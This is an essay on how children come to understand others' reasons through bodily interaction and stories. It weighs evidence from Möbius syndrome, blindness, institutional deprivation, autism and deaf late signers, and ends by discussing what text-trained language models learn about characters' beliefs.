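A toddler looking at a picture book with her father does much the same as she did earlier with toys. He points to the wolf, she looks at it, and they look at each other. But now they are attending together to something that isn't happening. Hutto and Gallagher describe stories as complex objects of joint attention, and think children could not learn from them in the normal way without the ability to attend jointly.

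The child must also care what happens in the story. Hutto and Gallagher say that she responds emotionally to the characters, as she does to people around her, and to some degree imaginatively identifies with them. Pretend play prepares her for this. Hutto and Gallagher quote the psychologist Katherine Nelson, who observed that children first produce narratives in action, when they play pretend games together. A child who plays the wolf has to growl at her friend and want to eat her, whatever she otherwise feels about her.

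These abilities may not all belong to the embodied base. A simulation theorist would say that a child who imagines being Little Red Riding Hood is simulating her. Hutto and Gallagher respond with the philosopher Gregory Currie's idea that a story invites us to take on a certain outlook, which we do partly through imitation and feeling. They distinguish this from using simulation to predict or explain what someone does. The distinction is reasonable, but children still use their own responses to take up someone else's position, which is close to what Gordon means by simulation.

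Pretend play raises a similar problem, because Leslie argued in 1987 that it depends on the same mechanism that later allows children to understand false beliefs. To pretend that a banana is a telephone, a child has to separate what the banana is from what someone is treating it as. If Leslie is right, a child who relies on pretend play to engage with stories also relies on some mindreading. His critics reply that a two-year-old can join in by acting as if the banana were a telephone, without thinking about anyone's mind.

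Hutto and Gallagher cite a brain-imaging study to support the role of emotion. In *Neural correlates of feeling sympathy*, Decety and Chaminade (2003) showed twelve young men short films of actors telling stories as if from their own lives. Some stories were sad, such as one about a relative's illness, and others were about everyday things like shopping. The actors told them with a happy, sad or neutral expression, so an actor sometimes told a sad story while looking happy. The viewers rated each actor's mood and likeability, and a scanner measured blood flow in their brains as they watched.

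Participants judged the actor's mood from the actor's expression, and whether the story was sad made no significant difference to their judgments. They liked the actors most when a sad story came with a sad expression and least when it came with a happy one. Sad stories increased activity in brain areas involved in emotion and in areas that are also active when people move. When an actor told a sad story with a happy expression, activity rose in frontal areas that Decety and Chaminade associate with social conflict.

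Hutto and Gallagher conclude that a clash between someone's expression and their story disrupts understanding. But Decety and Chaminade did not test whether the viewers understood the stories. The viewers may have understood that the man's relative was ill and disliked him for smiling about it. They could hardly have found the smile inappropriate without following the story. Nine of the twelve also said afterwards that some of the stories were very unlikely to have happened to the men telling them, so the acting may have caused some of their discomfort.

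Hutto and Gallagher add that the emotional areas were not active when the expression did not match. The paper's summary includes a similar statement, but the comparison used to identify these areas pooled all the expressions, so it cannot show that the areas were inactive for the mismatched ones. The study also does not favour interaction theory over its rivals. Decety and Chaminade suggest that the viewers were simulating the storytellers' feelings, and perhaps also using a theory of mind to follow their intentions.

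The mood ratings may be the most useful result for Gallagher. When the words and the expression disagreed, these men trusted the expression. This fits his claim that adults continue to rely on what they perceive in other people, even while listening to a story. The result does not show that anyone needs this ability to understand a story or learn from one.

### Does following a story already require mindreading?

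The psychologist Janet Astington raised a worry about circularity in 1990. To follow a story, a child has to know what the characters think and feel. If that requires a theory of mind, the child must have one before stories can teach her anything about reasons.

Astington used the psychologist Jerome Bruner's distinction between a story's "landscape of action", what happens and what people do, and its "landscape of consciousness", what those people know, think or feel, or fail to. Hutto and Gallagher reply that people can follow the landscape of action without the landscape of consciousness, and they rely on a 1990 experiment by Carol Feldman, Bruner and colleagues. One group of adults received a story that mentioned the characters' mental states, and another received the same story with the mental terms taken out. The two groups retold it in almost the same way, with no significant differences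 in the facts they recalled, the order they put them in or the kind of summary they gave of the story's meaning.

A theory theorist would have predicted the same result. If a story says that a window breaks downstairs at night and a woman picks up a poker and creeps towards the door, adult readers will assume that she thinks there is a burglar, even though the text mentions no belief. If Feldman and Bruner's readers filled in the missing beliefs like this, their retellings would match those of people who had read about the beliefs. The experiment therefore shows only that adults can do without the mental terms, and they may still have been mindreading. The lack of a significant difference is also weak evidence that the groups were alike, especially as Hutto and Gallagher do not say how many people took part.

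A later study by Joan Peskin and Astington is more relevant here because it tested children. For several weeks, one group of kindergarten children heard picture books rewritten to include many words like "think" and "know", while another group heard the same books without the added words. The first group used these words more in their own stories but did not understand them better. Peskin and Astington suggest that children learn more by working out for themselves what the characters are thinking. This supports Hutto and Gallagher's view that children learn by being actively involved, but it also suggests that following a good story takes some mindreading.

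One way to answer the worry about circularity is to look at children who cannot yet attribute beliefs. The philosopher Richard Menary notes that children begin telling stories in conversation soon after they turn two, with parents providing much of the structure, and that these early stories are mostly about actions. Hutto points out that children start with picture books that show objects, emotions and actions but not reasons. The embodied base could be enough to understand such stories and books. A toddler who understands her mother's frightened face, and sees what her mother is reaching for, can make some sense of a picture of a frightened girl running from a wolf. She will miss things, as many adults do at their first Shakespeare play, but still have some idea of what is going on.

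This is a good answer for simple stories, but it does not fully account for *Little Red Riding Hood*. To understand that story, a child has to realise that the girl takes the wolf for her grandmother, and she cannot learn this from faces or gestures. Hutto assumes that children already have a basic grasp of belief when they hear such stories. He and Gallagher think this grasp comes from conversations in which people see things differently, and they regard such conversations as an extension of pretend play. This avoids the circle but gives stories a smaller role, because children already know roughly what beliefs and desires are and learn from stories only how the two combine.

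It is doubtful whether children need stories even for that. A girl who knows that her brother wants a biscuit, and that he thinks the biscuits are in the cupboard, could probably work out where he will go without having heard a story about it. The Sally-Anne test seems to require the same step, since Sally's belief about the marble gives her no reason to look anywhere unless she wants it. Hutto could reply that children use the simple rule that people look for things where they think they are. But he would then need a test that distinguishes a child who knows many such rules from one who understands reasons.

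Stories are a more plausible source of the richer understanding that the Laura example requires. Interacting with someone over biscuits could not teach you that people sometimes travel to the other side of the world to get over a break-up.

### Where Gallagher and Hutto differ

Gallagher and Hutto both reject overly mentalistic accounts of understanding others. In *Narrative practice and understanding reasons*, Hutto (2006) warmly welcomes Gallagher's "limited aim" of showing that we can do without such accounts. The two differ more in what they propose instead.

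Their joint chapter allows two ways of using stories. You can learn folk psychology from them and then explain someone's action by her beliefs and desires, or you can fit the action directly into a story without mentioning either. Gallagher is more interested in the direct way. If your neighbour gives up her job because her father is ill and has nobody else to look after him, you understand what she is doing from her situation, her place in the family and what has happened so far. You don't seem to need the thought that she believes her father is ill.

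The psychologist Josef Perner and the philosopher Johannes Roessler have argued that young children explain most actions like this, by the facts that make them worth doing. Such explanations work as long as people know the facts. If your neighbour's father had recovered last week and nobody had told her, his illness could no longer explain why she resigned, and you would have to say she believed he was still ill. Gallagher can accept this, because he thinks folk psychology is for cases where something has gone wrong. But you need to be able to tell when it has, so you must have some idea of what she knows even when you don't think about it.

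In *Self-Interpretation and Social Cognition*, Gallagher extends the narrative approach to how people understand themselves. He describes self-understanding as including knowledge of one's bodily skills, emotional life, history and relations with others, as well as familiarity with one's own mental states. Children begin to form a story about themselves through the stories they use to understand other people. On this view, narrative competence continues to draw on its embodied base.

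Hutto agrees that many stories help us understand people, but he gives a special role to those in which characters act on beliefs and desires. Only these stories show children how beliefs and desires combine, so a child who heard only stories about what people did would not learn from them how to give reasons. The neighbour's story would help her understand the neighbour, but it would not teach her folk psychology in Hutto's strict sense.

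A more radical view about minds underlies this. In *Radicalizing Enactivism* (2013), Hutto and Erik Myin argue that basic minds, including those of infants, have no representational content. A state has content if it represents things as being a certain way, and so can be true or false, or accurate or inaccurate. The number of rings in a tree trunk varies with the tree's age, but the rings are not a true or false claim about it. Similarly, they say, an infant's brain can respond reliably to a smile without representing that someone is happy. They think content begins with language and other shared practices.

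Gallagher is also suspicious of inner representations, but he describes infants as perceiving what people intend and finding meaning in their movements. He thinks stories extend an understanding that children already have. Hutto thinks children have a rich set of responses before language, but that understanding someone's reasons is a different kind of achievement. His view gives a clear account of what infants lack, but critics ask how children whose mental states have no content could begin to understand reasons through stories, since even the first sentence of a story has to mean something to them. Hutto answers that children gradually become capable of thoughts with content as other people draw them into using words and symbols.

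The difference affects how much it should matter if someone lacks the embodied base. If Gallagher is right, that person should also have trouble with stories, because we still use the ability to perceive what people feel and intend when we follow a story. Hutto's view leaves more room for the possibility that bodily interaction is only how children come to learn the practice of giving reasons, and that someone who learned it another way could take part.

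### Zahavi's objection

The philosopher Dan Zahavi, who has written with Gallagher and shares his background in phenomenology, thinks narrative accounts leave out part of what it is to meet another person. He argues this in *Self and Other: The Limits of Narrative Understanding*, which is in the same 2007 volume as Hutto's paper.

Zahavi accepts that a story can tell you a great deal about someone's character, her values and what she has done. But he argues that she must have experiences before she can have a story, and that these are hers whether or not anyone makes a story of them. An infant, for example, can be in pain without having a story about it. When you meet another person, you do not live through her experiences as she does. Zahavi thinks this is part of what makes her another person, and that there is always more to her than the stories you tell about her.

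You could know Laura's whole history, for example, and have an excellent account of why she is going to India. When you sit down opposite her, she can still tell you that you have got her wrong, or laugh, or be hurt that you thought you understood her completely. If you treated her only as a character in your account, you would miss something even if every sentence in it were true.

Gallagher and Hutto can agree with most of this, because they never thought that stories were the whole of understanding. The objection works better against philosophers who think that a self is a story. But it does count against their joint chapter's claim that we see the other person in the framework of a story in which we either have a part or do not, because Zahavi thinks the other person is present to us before we put her in any story.

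However, Zahavi's argument concerns what it is to encounter someone, not what it takes to explain their actions. A biographer who has never met her subject may understand his reasons better than his friends do. Zahavi gives us grounds to say that the biographer has missed something about him, but not that her explanations are worse as a result.

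## What happens when a person's bodily interaction is restricted?

A biographer who has never met her subject has still been exchanging looks and sounds with other people since she was a baby. To find out whether she needed that interaction to explain her subject's reasons, we would have to compare her with someone who never had it. Researchers have no such person to study, but they can study people who grew up without part of it. Some cannot move their faces, some have never seen a face, and some spent their first years in institutions where hardly anyone played with them.

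The layered account makes a rough prediction about these people. If children draw on the embodied base when they learn from stories, a child with less of that base should learn less from them, or learn more slowly. The size of the effect depends on whether something else can replace the missing part, which the account does not specify.

### Faces that cannot move

People with Möbius syndrome, whose faces are paralysed from birth, cannot return a smile or make the tiny, involuntary facial movements with which most people copy the expressions they see. Many also cannot move their eyes sideways, so they turn their heads to follow things. But they can see other people's faces, hear voices, gesture, point and talk. They lack one important part of primary intersubjectivity but can still take part in most of secondary intersubjectivity.

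Krueger and Michael (2012), in *Gestural coupling and social cognition*, use Möbius syndrome to test what they call strong interactionism. On this view, people understand each other mainly by coordinating their bodies, which can make individual reasoning unnecessary. They think the view predicts severe difficulties for anyone who cannot coordinate facial expressions. One version of simulation theory makes a similar prediction. On that version, we recognise an emotion by copying the expression, feeling a trace of the emotion and then naming what we feel.

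Their main evidence against both is a 2010 internet study by Kathleen Bogart and David Matsumoto. Bogart and Matsumoto showed 42 photographs of faces to 37 people with Möbius syndrome and 37 people without it, matched for age and sex, and asked them to pick each face's emotion from a list. The two groups were equally accurate. Earlier studies had each tested one to three people with the syndrome and got conflicting results.

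Naming the emotion in a photograph is fairly easy, so Vannuscorps, Andres and Caramazza set harder tests in *Efficient recognition of facial expressions does not require motor simulation* (2020). Participants had to recognise expressions shown for 150 milliseconds, judge states of mind from the eyes alone, and tell real smiles from forced ones. Two of the 11 people with Möbius syndrome did about as well as 25 highly educated young adults on all five tests of expression, and one of those two had among the most severe facial paralysis in the group. The other nine fell short on at least one test, but seven of them did as badly or worse at recognising faces or hearing emotion in a voice. The syndrome also often affects eyesight, so facial paralysis may not have caused their difficulties with expressions.

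Two cases are enough to show that someone can recognise expressions well without ever having made them, but not that moving your own face makes no difference. In *On the Role of Sensorimotor Experience in Facial Expression Perception*, Japee (2024) describes her team's finding that people with the syndrome need a stronger expression to detect happiness or fear in a face, although they read emotion from bodies normally.

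The newest study suggests that the degree of paralysis matters. Sessa, Schiano Lomoriello and colleagues (2026), in *Facial palsy reveals the sensorimotor contribution to facial-emotion recognition*, tested how well 15 people with Möbius syndrome and 19 people whose faces became paralysed later in life recognised facial expressions. On average, neither group differed from matched controls. Within the Möbius group, though, people with more facial movement recognised more expressions, both clear ones posed by actors and ambiguous ones from ordinary people (correlations of 0.62 and 0.64). Among those paralysed later, the link was well supported only for ambiguous expressions (0.60, against 0.41 for clear ones). Sessa and colleagues suggest that moving your face early in life helps you learn what clear expressions look like.

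This would fit Gallagher's theory, but the groups are small, and a difference between 0.62 and 0.41 could easily be chance. The contrast was sharper when the researchers compared only people with similar degrees of paralysis, but that left 12 in one group and 14 in the other. Their model also predicts that a mildly affected person with Möbius syndrome would recognise 92 per cent of the clear expressions and 69 per cent of the ambiguous ones, whereas 117 adults without paralysis in the same project averaged 82 and 55 per cent. Slight paralysis should not make anyone better than average at reading faces, so the model's predictions may reflect something besides facial movement.

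None of these studies asked anyone to explain an action. The nearest thing to evidence about stories comes from Jonathan Cole and Henrietta Spalding's interviews, which Krueger and Michael draw on. Children with Möbius syndrome tend to be keen readers, and many say they learned about emotions and social life from the characters in books. Adults describe watching other people closely to work out what those people feel. One woman said that even in her forties all her gestures were voluntary, and that she had taught herself to make them by watching others as a child. A man described having a repertoire of laughs for different situations.

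Krueger and Michael conclude that bodily coordination and deliberate thinking work together, and that one can do more when the other does less. This seems right, and it counts against the view that detached observation is always a poor substitute for interaction. But it doesn't show that people can learn about others from books without the embodied base, because these readers had been hearing voices and seeing faces since birth.

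In *In your face* (2014), Gallagher accepts that people with Möbius syndrome may find other ways to interact. He adds that part of the problem lies with other people, who expect a face to respond and feel uncomfortable when it doesn't. Michael, Bogart and colleagues found some support for this in *Training in Compensatory Strategies Enhances Rapport in Interactions* (2015). They taught five teenagers with the syndrome to make more use of gestures and other alternatives to facial expression. The teenagers' rapport with their conversation partners improved, although their faces moved no more than before.

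### Growing up blind

Blindness from birth takes away much more. A blind baby cannot see a smile, follow a gaze or a pointing finger, or look back and forth between a toy and her father's face. She can still hear voices, touch and be touched, take turns, and later converse. According to *Moving, Seeing, Hearing, Smelling and Tasting* (2026), a review of early development, blind infants start fewer exchanges than sighted ones and sometimes freeze when someone speaks to them or touches them. Their parents often have to say more explicitly what they feel and intend. Joint attention develops later and relies on sound and touch.

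If bodily interaction matters, restricting it should affect later understanding, and several studies have found such an effect. In *Theory of Mind Development in Children With Congenital Visual Impairment*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) read false-belief stories aloud and questioned 60 sighted children aged seven to ten, 33 legally blind children with some sight, and 23 totally blind children. The totally blind children scored lower than the sighted ones, and the legally blind children scored in between. Sighted children answered every question correctly from age eight, and visually impaired children did so from age eleven.

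Part of this delay may come from language. At nine, the sighted children averaged 53 points on a vocabulary test and the legally blind children 37. Yang and colleagues found that the gap in false-belief scores depended partly on vocabulary. They also gave 166 visually impaired people aged seven to nineteen a harder task, recognising when someone has said something tactless without meaning to. Older participants and those with better verbal ability did better, but how much they could see made no significant difference.

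Some researchers have found no delay. *Pragmatic Abilities in Children with Congenital Visual Impairment* (2012) reports that visually impaired children did as well as others on suitable verbal tasks. But many of these children were older, and Yang and colleagues point out that 21 of the 24 had some sight. *Exploring Theory of Mind Use in Blind Adults During Natural Communication* cites evidence that only children whose blindness has a neurological cause are delayed. Yang and colleagues excluded children with brain injuries and still found a delay, so neurological causes probably don't fully explain it.

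Blind people seem to catch up, whatever the size of the delay. Bedny, Pascual-Leone and Saxe (2009), in *Growing up blind does not change the neural bases*, scanned the brains of adults who had been blind from birth while they listened to stories about what people believed. The same regions responded as in sighted adults, even when the characters' beliefs came from seeing something. These adults had never seen a face, yet they appear to follow stories about other people's minds in the usual way, though activity in the same regions does not prove that two people understand a story equally well.

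Blindness therefore fits the layered account reasonably well, as long as the account does not require vision. Children with less access to other people take longer to understand them, and do so by other means. But Gopnik would expect this too, since a child with less evidence should take longer to build a theory of mind.

### Children adopted from Romanian institutions

In the early 1990s, British families adopted children from Romanian institutions where conditions were appalling. The English and Romanian Adoptees study followed 165 children from Romania and 52 adopted within the UK. *The adult outcome of childhood quasi‐autism arising following extreme institutional deprivation* (2023) reports that the Romanian children had typically entered institutions in their first few months and stayed for one to 43 months. Unlike blind infants, they could see and hear, but few adults had time to play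 with them. Their early experience of both layers of the embodied base was therefore poor through every sense.

*Controversies in autism* reports that 16 of the 144 Romanian children followed in one part of the study developed behaviour resembling autism, but none of the UK adoptees did. A quarter of the 16 no longer showed it by age eleven. In a Dutch study, 13 of 80 children adopted from Romania scored in the autistic range on a questionnaire.

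Emma Colvert and colleagues reported in 2008 on a test that comes closer to explaining actions by reasons. At eleven, the adoptees heard short stories in which characters said things that were not literally true, and had to explain why the characters said them. A character might be joking, lying or trying to spare someone's feelings. The Romanian adoptees did worse than the UK adoptees, especially if they had spent more than six months in an institution. *Increased moral condemnation of accidental harm in institutionalized adolescents* (2018) found that adolescents who had grown up in institutions were less willing than others to excuse someone who had caused harm by accident. This unwillingness was associated with difficulties in understanding other people's minds.

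The layered account predicts these results, but they are poor evidence for it because the children missed conversation, stories and often adequate food as well as play and affection. *How Early Experience Shapes Human Development* reports that the later children leave institutions, the lower their IQs tend to be. If a child struggles to explain why a character in a story lied, the cause might be that nobody smiled at her when she was a baby, that nobody read to her when she was two, or that she finds reasoning of any kind harder.

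The children who did well are more informative. The increased risk of lasting difficulties was almost entirely confined to those who had spent more than six months in an institution. Those who left sooner did about as well as the UK adoptees, even though they had missed much of the face-to-face play that Trevarthen filmed. Life in a family seems to have made up for it. Primary intersubjectivity may therefore matter a great deal even if it doesn't have to begin at the usual age.

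### Autism

Unlike the people described so far, autistic people have nothing blocking their view of others or keeping others away. But psychologists have for decades treated autism as a test of theories about how people understand minds. Baron-Cohen and others attributed it to an impaired theory of mind, sometimes called "mindblindness".

In *Understanding Interpersonal Problems in Autism* (2004), Gallagher rejects this explanation along with the rest of theory theory. He proposes that the differences begin in perception and movement, and affect primary and secondary intersubjectivity. This would also explain non-social features of autism, such as unusual responses to sound or touch. Many autistic people pass false-belief tests, and Gallagher thinks that some do so by theorising explicitly where others rely on interaction. De Jaegher makes a related suggestion in *Embodiment and sense-making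 in autism* (2013), and notes that teaching autistic people social rules does not necessarily help them interact more fluently.

Some autistic people describe themselves in similar terms. Temple Grandin, an animal scientist, told the neurologist Oliver Sacks that she often felt like "an anthropologist on Mars". She had built up a mental library of scenes of people's behaviour in different circumstances, and replayed them to predict what someone would do next. This sounds more like consulting past cases than applying general principles, so it is not obviously theorising in the theory theorist's sense.

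Others reject the idea that they are making up for something they lack. The autistic activist Jim Sinclair told parents in 1993 that a child who does not respond as they expect can still relate to people. Sinclair compared their situation to an intimate conversation with someone who does not speak your language. Neither person understands the other, so it would be strange to blame only one of them.

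In 2012, Damian Milton, an autistic sociologist, developed this idea into what he called the double empathy problem. He argued that autistic and non-autistic people have trouble understanding each other because their experiences and ways of communicating differ. *Beyond the Core-Deficit Hypothesis in Developmental Disorders* (2020) cites research suggesting that autistic people's apparent difficulty in understanding other minds may apply only to those of non-autistic people.

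The evidence for the double empathy account is mixed. In 2020 Catherine Crompton and colleagues had people pass a story along a chain, each telling it to the next. Chains of autistic people preserved it as well as chains of non-autistic people, while mixed chains lost more of the detail. In a larger study of more than 300 people, published in 2025, Crompton's team found no such loss in mixed chains. This result still counts against the idea that autistic people are poor at passing on what they hear, but it doesn't support the claim that there is a special problem between the two groups. Lucy Livingston and colleagues urge caution about the double empathy account on more general grounds. Bollen and van Grunsven (2025), in *In Defense of the Double Empathy Problem Hypothesis*, defend it as a badly needed alternative to mainstream research.

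Long, Catmur and Bird (2025), in *The theory of mind hypothesis of autism*, conclude that no existing account adequately explains how autistic people understand minds, and that the usual tests have serious flaws. They reject the claim that autistic people lack a theory of mind, a claim that conflicts with the evidence and with what autistic people report. They propose that minds vary along many dimensions, and that we understand someone better when we have a good idea of what kind of mind she has. If so, a test whose characters are all non-autistic may be easier for non-autistic people, just as a test about Samoan village life would be easier for Samoans.

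This argument continues. LaCroix (2026), in *Autism and the Pseudoscience of Mind*, argues that researchers should have abandoned even the weaker claim that autistic people have difficulty with theory of mind. A commentary on his article, *Do autistic people have degrees of disability in 'theory of mind'?*, replies that he ignores very many meta-analyses showing an average difference. Both sides could be partly right, since many studies can find the same difference in test scores without establishing what the test measures.

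The double empathy account fits interaction theory in that it locates a difficulty in what happens between two people, as De Jaegher and Di Paolo do with the delayed video call. But it undermines the use of autism as a case in which the embodied base is weak and explicit reasoning takes over. An autistic child may have plenty of bodily interaction that works well for her, particularly with people like her, and we would miss it if we looked only for the kind Trevarthen filmed.

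### Deaf children who learn to sign late

Deaf children with hearing parents are in nearly the opposite situation to blind children. They can see faces, follow a gaze and share a toy, but they may have little access to conversation or stories for years. According to *Theory of Mind Development in Deaf and Hard-of-Hearing Individuals* (2025), a systematic review, 90 to 95 per cent of deaf children are born to hearing families. Many of these parents know little about sign language when their child is born. Deaf children of deaf parents are usually exposed to a language from birth, and they do not show the same delays in theory of mind.

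The embodied base does not seem to be enough for understanding false beliefs. *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* describes studies in which the late signers' understanding of false belief lagged along with their language, even on tests designed to be as non-verbal as possible. The children who did best had larger vocabularies and a better grasp of sentences like "she thinks that the keys are on the hook", which can be true even when the keys are somewhere else.

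Deaf children who came together in new schools in Nicaragua from the late 1970s created their own sign language. The first children had few signs for thinking and knowing, and those who came later developed more. Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas tested adults from the first group with picture stories that needed hardly any language. Most of these adults failed to choose the ending that fitted a character's false belief, while younger signers generally succeeded. Two years later, the older signers had learned more signs for mental states and did much better.

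The older signers were in their twenties. They had families, friends and jobs, and had looked at other people's faces all their lives, so it is hard to believe that they lacked the embodied base. The study was small, but it is some of the best support for Hutto's view that understanding beliefs requires language as well as bodily engagement.

Brain studies suggest the same conclusion. In *Reduced neural selectivity for mental states in deaf children with delayed exposure*, Richardson, Koster-Hale and colleagues (2020) found that brain regions that normally respond specifically to other people's mental states were less selective in deaf children who were first exposed to sign language late. Bedny and colleagues found typical responses in blind adults, who had language from the start. We can't compare the studies directly, because one tested children and the other adults, but they suggest that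 hearing or seeing people talk about minds matters more for these regions than seeing faces.

But late access to language also affects interaction. Hearing parents tend to get a child's attention by sound, which does not work well with a deaf baby, and the 2025 review cites evidence that these parents are, on average, less responsive and flexible when they play with their child. *Theory of Mind and Reading Comprehension in Deaf and Hard-of-Hearing Signing Children* (2016) found delays even in signing children whose parents mainly used sign language, and suggests that a setting rich in sign may be necessary but not sufficient. *Deafness, Hearing Loss and the Development of Mental State Reasoning Skills* describes a study in which the age at which deaf young adults had learned to sign did not predict how well they understood minds, though the study had several problems.

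These cases also don't separate the effect of stories from that of other conversation. A deaf child who learns to sign at six has missed bedtime stories, arguments about whose turn it is, and explanations of why Granny is cross. Nearly all the studies of deaf children tested their understanding of the concept of belief, so they support only Hutto's claims about conversation.

### Losing one channel and losing them all

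People with Möbius syndrome show that you can recognise emotions without being able to express them on your face, and blind people show that you can follow stories about minds without having seen anyone. A single person who manages it is enough to prove either point. But these cases don't show that people could understand others without any bodily interaction, because other forms of interaction may make up for the one that is missing.

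Everyone described here could still interact bodily with other people in some way. Blind babies have voices and touch. The Romanian children had each other, some contact with staff, and later a family. Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing at nineteen months, was held by her mother and later had a teacher who spelled words into her hand. We can therefore learn from these cases whether a particular channel is an enabling condition for understanding people, but not whether the embodied base as a whole is. A language model trained only on text differs because it has no infant interaction through any channel.

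Interaction theory's flexibility makes it hard to test. If voices can replace faces and touch can replace both, then almost anyone who understands other people will have had enough interaction to meet the theory's requirements. To make it testable, Gallagher would have to specify how much interaction is too little. The Romanian adoptees provide the only rough figure. Those who left institutions within six months mostly recovered, but they did so in families who talked to them, played with them and read them stories.

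## Does a model trained on text acquire only the narrative layer?

A language model trained only on text has had no bodily interaction with others, but it has learned from more writing than any person could read. On the layered account, such a model might acquire narrative competence without the embodied base. Some enactivists deny even this, because they think following a story means taking part in something with other people. Others argue that writing preserves so much of how people interact that a model learns more from it than how stories go.

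### What writing preserves

In 1944 Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a short film of moving geometrical shapes. Van Dijk (2025), in *Theory of Mind in Language, Minds, and Machines*, quotes a viewer who took two of the shapes for lovers and a third for a villain spying on them. Someone who read only this description would know that the villain was spying, but not how the shape moved or why its movement looked like spying. Much writing about people leaves out the same kind of detail. When a novelist writes that a woman sounded impatient, readers can imagine the sound because they have heard impatient people. If Gallagher is right that we directly perceive what others feel and intend, writing often reports these feelings and intentions but includes little of the movement and sound through which we perceive them.

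Writers sometimes describe faces in detail, so a model can learn that a smile that fades too fast may be false. But primary intersubjectivity also involves responding to someone at the right moment, and writing hardly records this timing. A transcript of what the mothers said in Murray and Trevarthen's experiment would not show why the babies turned away from the recordings.

People also tend not to write down what everyone present can see. *Agentic Large Language Models* (Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that suggests how such gaps affect a model. Researchers trained models on taxi routes in Manhattan, and the models learned to predict the next turn almost perfectly. Their predictions became much worse when a ride included an unusual but possible detour. When the researchers reconstructed the street map that the predictions implied, it was full of streets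 that could not exist, because the drivers' sensible routes had covered too little of the city. Writers likewise mention only part of what goes on between people, so a model may predict descriptions of behaviour very well and still have an incomplete picture of the behaviour itself.

Shared attention leaves clearer traces in text. Van Dijk's dissertation introduces a collection of 619 stories that 442 Dutch children aged four to twelve made up and told. In one, "a girl" goes to the zoo, and a few lines later she is "the sister" of a boy who is still there. As van Dijk points out, the change from "a" to "the" marks her as someone the listeners already have in mind. To predict these articles, a model has to keep track of what the writer and reader already share. The articles are a record of shared attention to a story, but not to anything in the room. If a father points at something and tells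 his daughter to "look at that", someone who only reads his words can't tell what "that" is.

Training text contains an enormous number of stories. Van Duijn and colleagues describe fairy tales, novels and film scripts as large training sets for theory of mind. Their example is Little Red Riding Hood, which puts the language model in the position of Hutto's listening child. But the model has no adult to put on the wolf's voice, ask why the girl acted as she did and correct the answer. Study guides and online arguments about characters' motives contain some of the same commentary, but nobody wrote them with a particular listener's mistakes in mind.

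### Can a model learn from stories without the embodied base?

The argument that a model acquires only the narrative layer starts from Hutto's reply to Goldman that the pattern of belief, desire and action is in the words of stories. Children may need the embodied base to care about a story, but a model can learn from one without caring, because training adjusts it on every passage, dull or exciting. The quantity of text makes up for the missing interaction. According to van Duijn and colleagues, models need several orders of magnitude more language than children before they begin to pass tests about beliefs.

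Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms*, looked for the results of this learning in three small models. They used a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many simpler patterns, called features, and picked out those that were more active the more a text resembled a story. A text counted as more story-like if it had characters who act and experience things, a clear sequence of events, and a world the reader can imagine. In the largest model, Llama-3.1-8B, 1,211 features (about one in a thousand) met the standard.

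The researchers then switched these features off and prompted the model for stories. On a five-point scale, the prominence of characters fell by about 1.5 points, compared with less than 0.1 when they switched off the same number of features at random. When they requested a story about repairing a bicycle, the intact model wrote about a cyclist who swerved to avoid a car and fell off. With only the character features switched off, it gave advice on repairing a bicycle. Switching off the character features also disrupted the sequence of events more than switching off the event features did. These models seem to organise stories around people who do things, as Hutto's account requires.

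Switching off the story features also made the models worse at following stories. In one test, a model picks the more sensible of two endings to a four-sentence story. Llama normally got 85 per cent right, and the smaller Gemma-2-2B got 83. Switching off the story features lowered Llama's score by 6 percentage points more than switching off random features did, and Gemma's by 9 points more. There was no such extra drop on elementary science questions. This is good evidence that the models had learned something particular to stories.

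The evidence about reasons is weaker. Liu and colleagues also used questions about unstated causes and effects in people's blog posts, which come closer to asking why someone did something. On these questions, the extra loss was only two or three points. Some of the features also seem to respond to punctuation, so the models may have learned the style of stories as well as their content.

### What models learn from the word "thinks"

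Researchers have often tested whether language models can tell what a character believes. By 2024 they had reported that large models did as well as adults on such tests, but Tomer Ullman had shown in 2023 that small changes to a story could make a model fail. In October 2026, van Duijn and colleagues similarly judged that the leading models match people on many of these tests but that small changes can still cause errors.

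In *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026) tested 17 models on 16 versions each of 12 short stories built like the Sally-Anne test, 192 in all. In half of the versions, the character sees someone move her object, and in the other half she misses it. The last sentence stops just before naming a place, and describes either what she thinks ("thinks the book is in the") or what she does ("goes to get the book from the"). The researchers measured which of the two places each model gave a higher probability as the next word. They also varied the order in which the story mentioned the places, so that a model could not succeed by always choosing the one mentioned last.

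The word "thinks" made a large difference. It helped models when the character's belief was false and hurt them when it was true. The pattern is clearest in a family of models called OLMo 2. Its training text is public, and the researchers confirmed that it did not contain the test stories. They reported how often each model was right after its initial training on text. The same results, expressed as how often it chose the old place, look like this:

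| Last sentence | Character saw the move? | 1B | 7B | 13B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What she does | No | 25% | 4% | 54% | 83% |
| What she does | Yes | 23% | 0% | 10% | 25% |
| What she thinks | No | 29% | 56% | 94% | 98% |
| What she thinks | Yes | 25% | 31% | 81% | 65% |

The column headings give each model's size in billions of adjustable settings. A reader who followed every story would choose the old place every time the character missed the move, and never when she saw it. When the sentence contained "thinks", the 13B model chose the old place 94 per cent of the time if the character had missed the move and 81 per cent of the time if she had watched the object go to the new place, so its choice depended little on what she had seen.

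Kouwenhoven and colleagues explain this by how people use the word "thinks". If you know the keys are on the hook, you usually say your friend knows they are there. You say she thinks so when you are unsure or know she is wrong. A model trained on such sentences learns to associate "thinks" with a mistake. The researchers tested this explanation on a version of the 7B model. They measured how its internal activity differed between sentences with and without "thinks", then added that difference while it processed sentences without the word. The model got better at stories with a false belief and worse at stories with a true one. When they subtracted the difference from sentences that did contain "thinks", it got better at stories with a true belief.

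Gallagher's account would suggest that people write about what others think mainly when ordinary understanding fails. If so, these models have learned this pattern from human writing and exaggerated it. Adults show a similar but much weaker bias.

The sentences about what the character does are more relevant to reasons, because completing them requires considering both that she wants the book and where she believes it is. The 32B model chose the old place 83 per cent of the time when she had missed the move and 25 per cent when she had seen it. This gap is bigger than the one with "thinks", so the model was using what the character had seen and not just reacting to that word. It could still have relied on the simple rule that people go back to where they last saw a thing, which is roughly what Apperly and Butterfill think infants do. Each figure in the table is also based on only 48 questions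 about 12 stories, and the models are much smaller than the leading ones.

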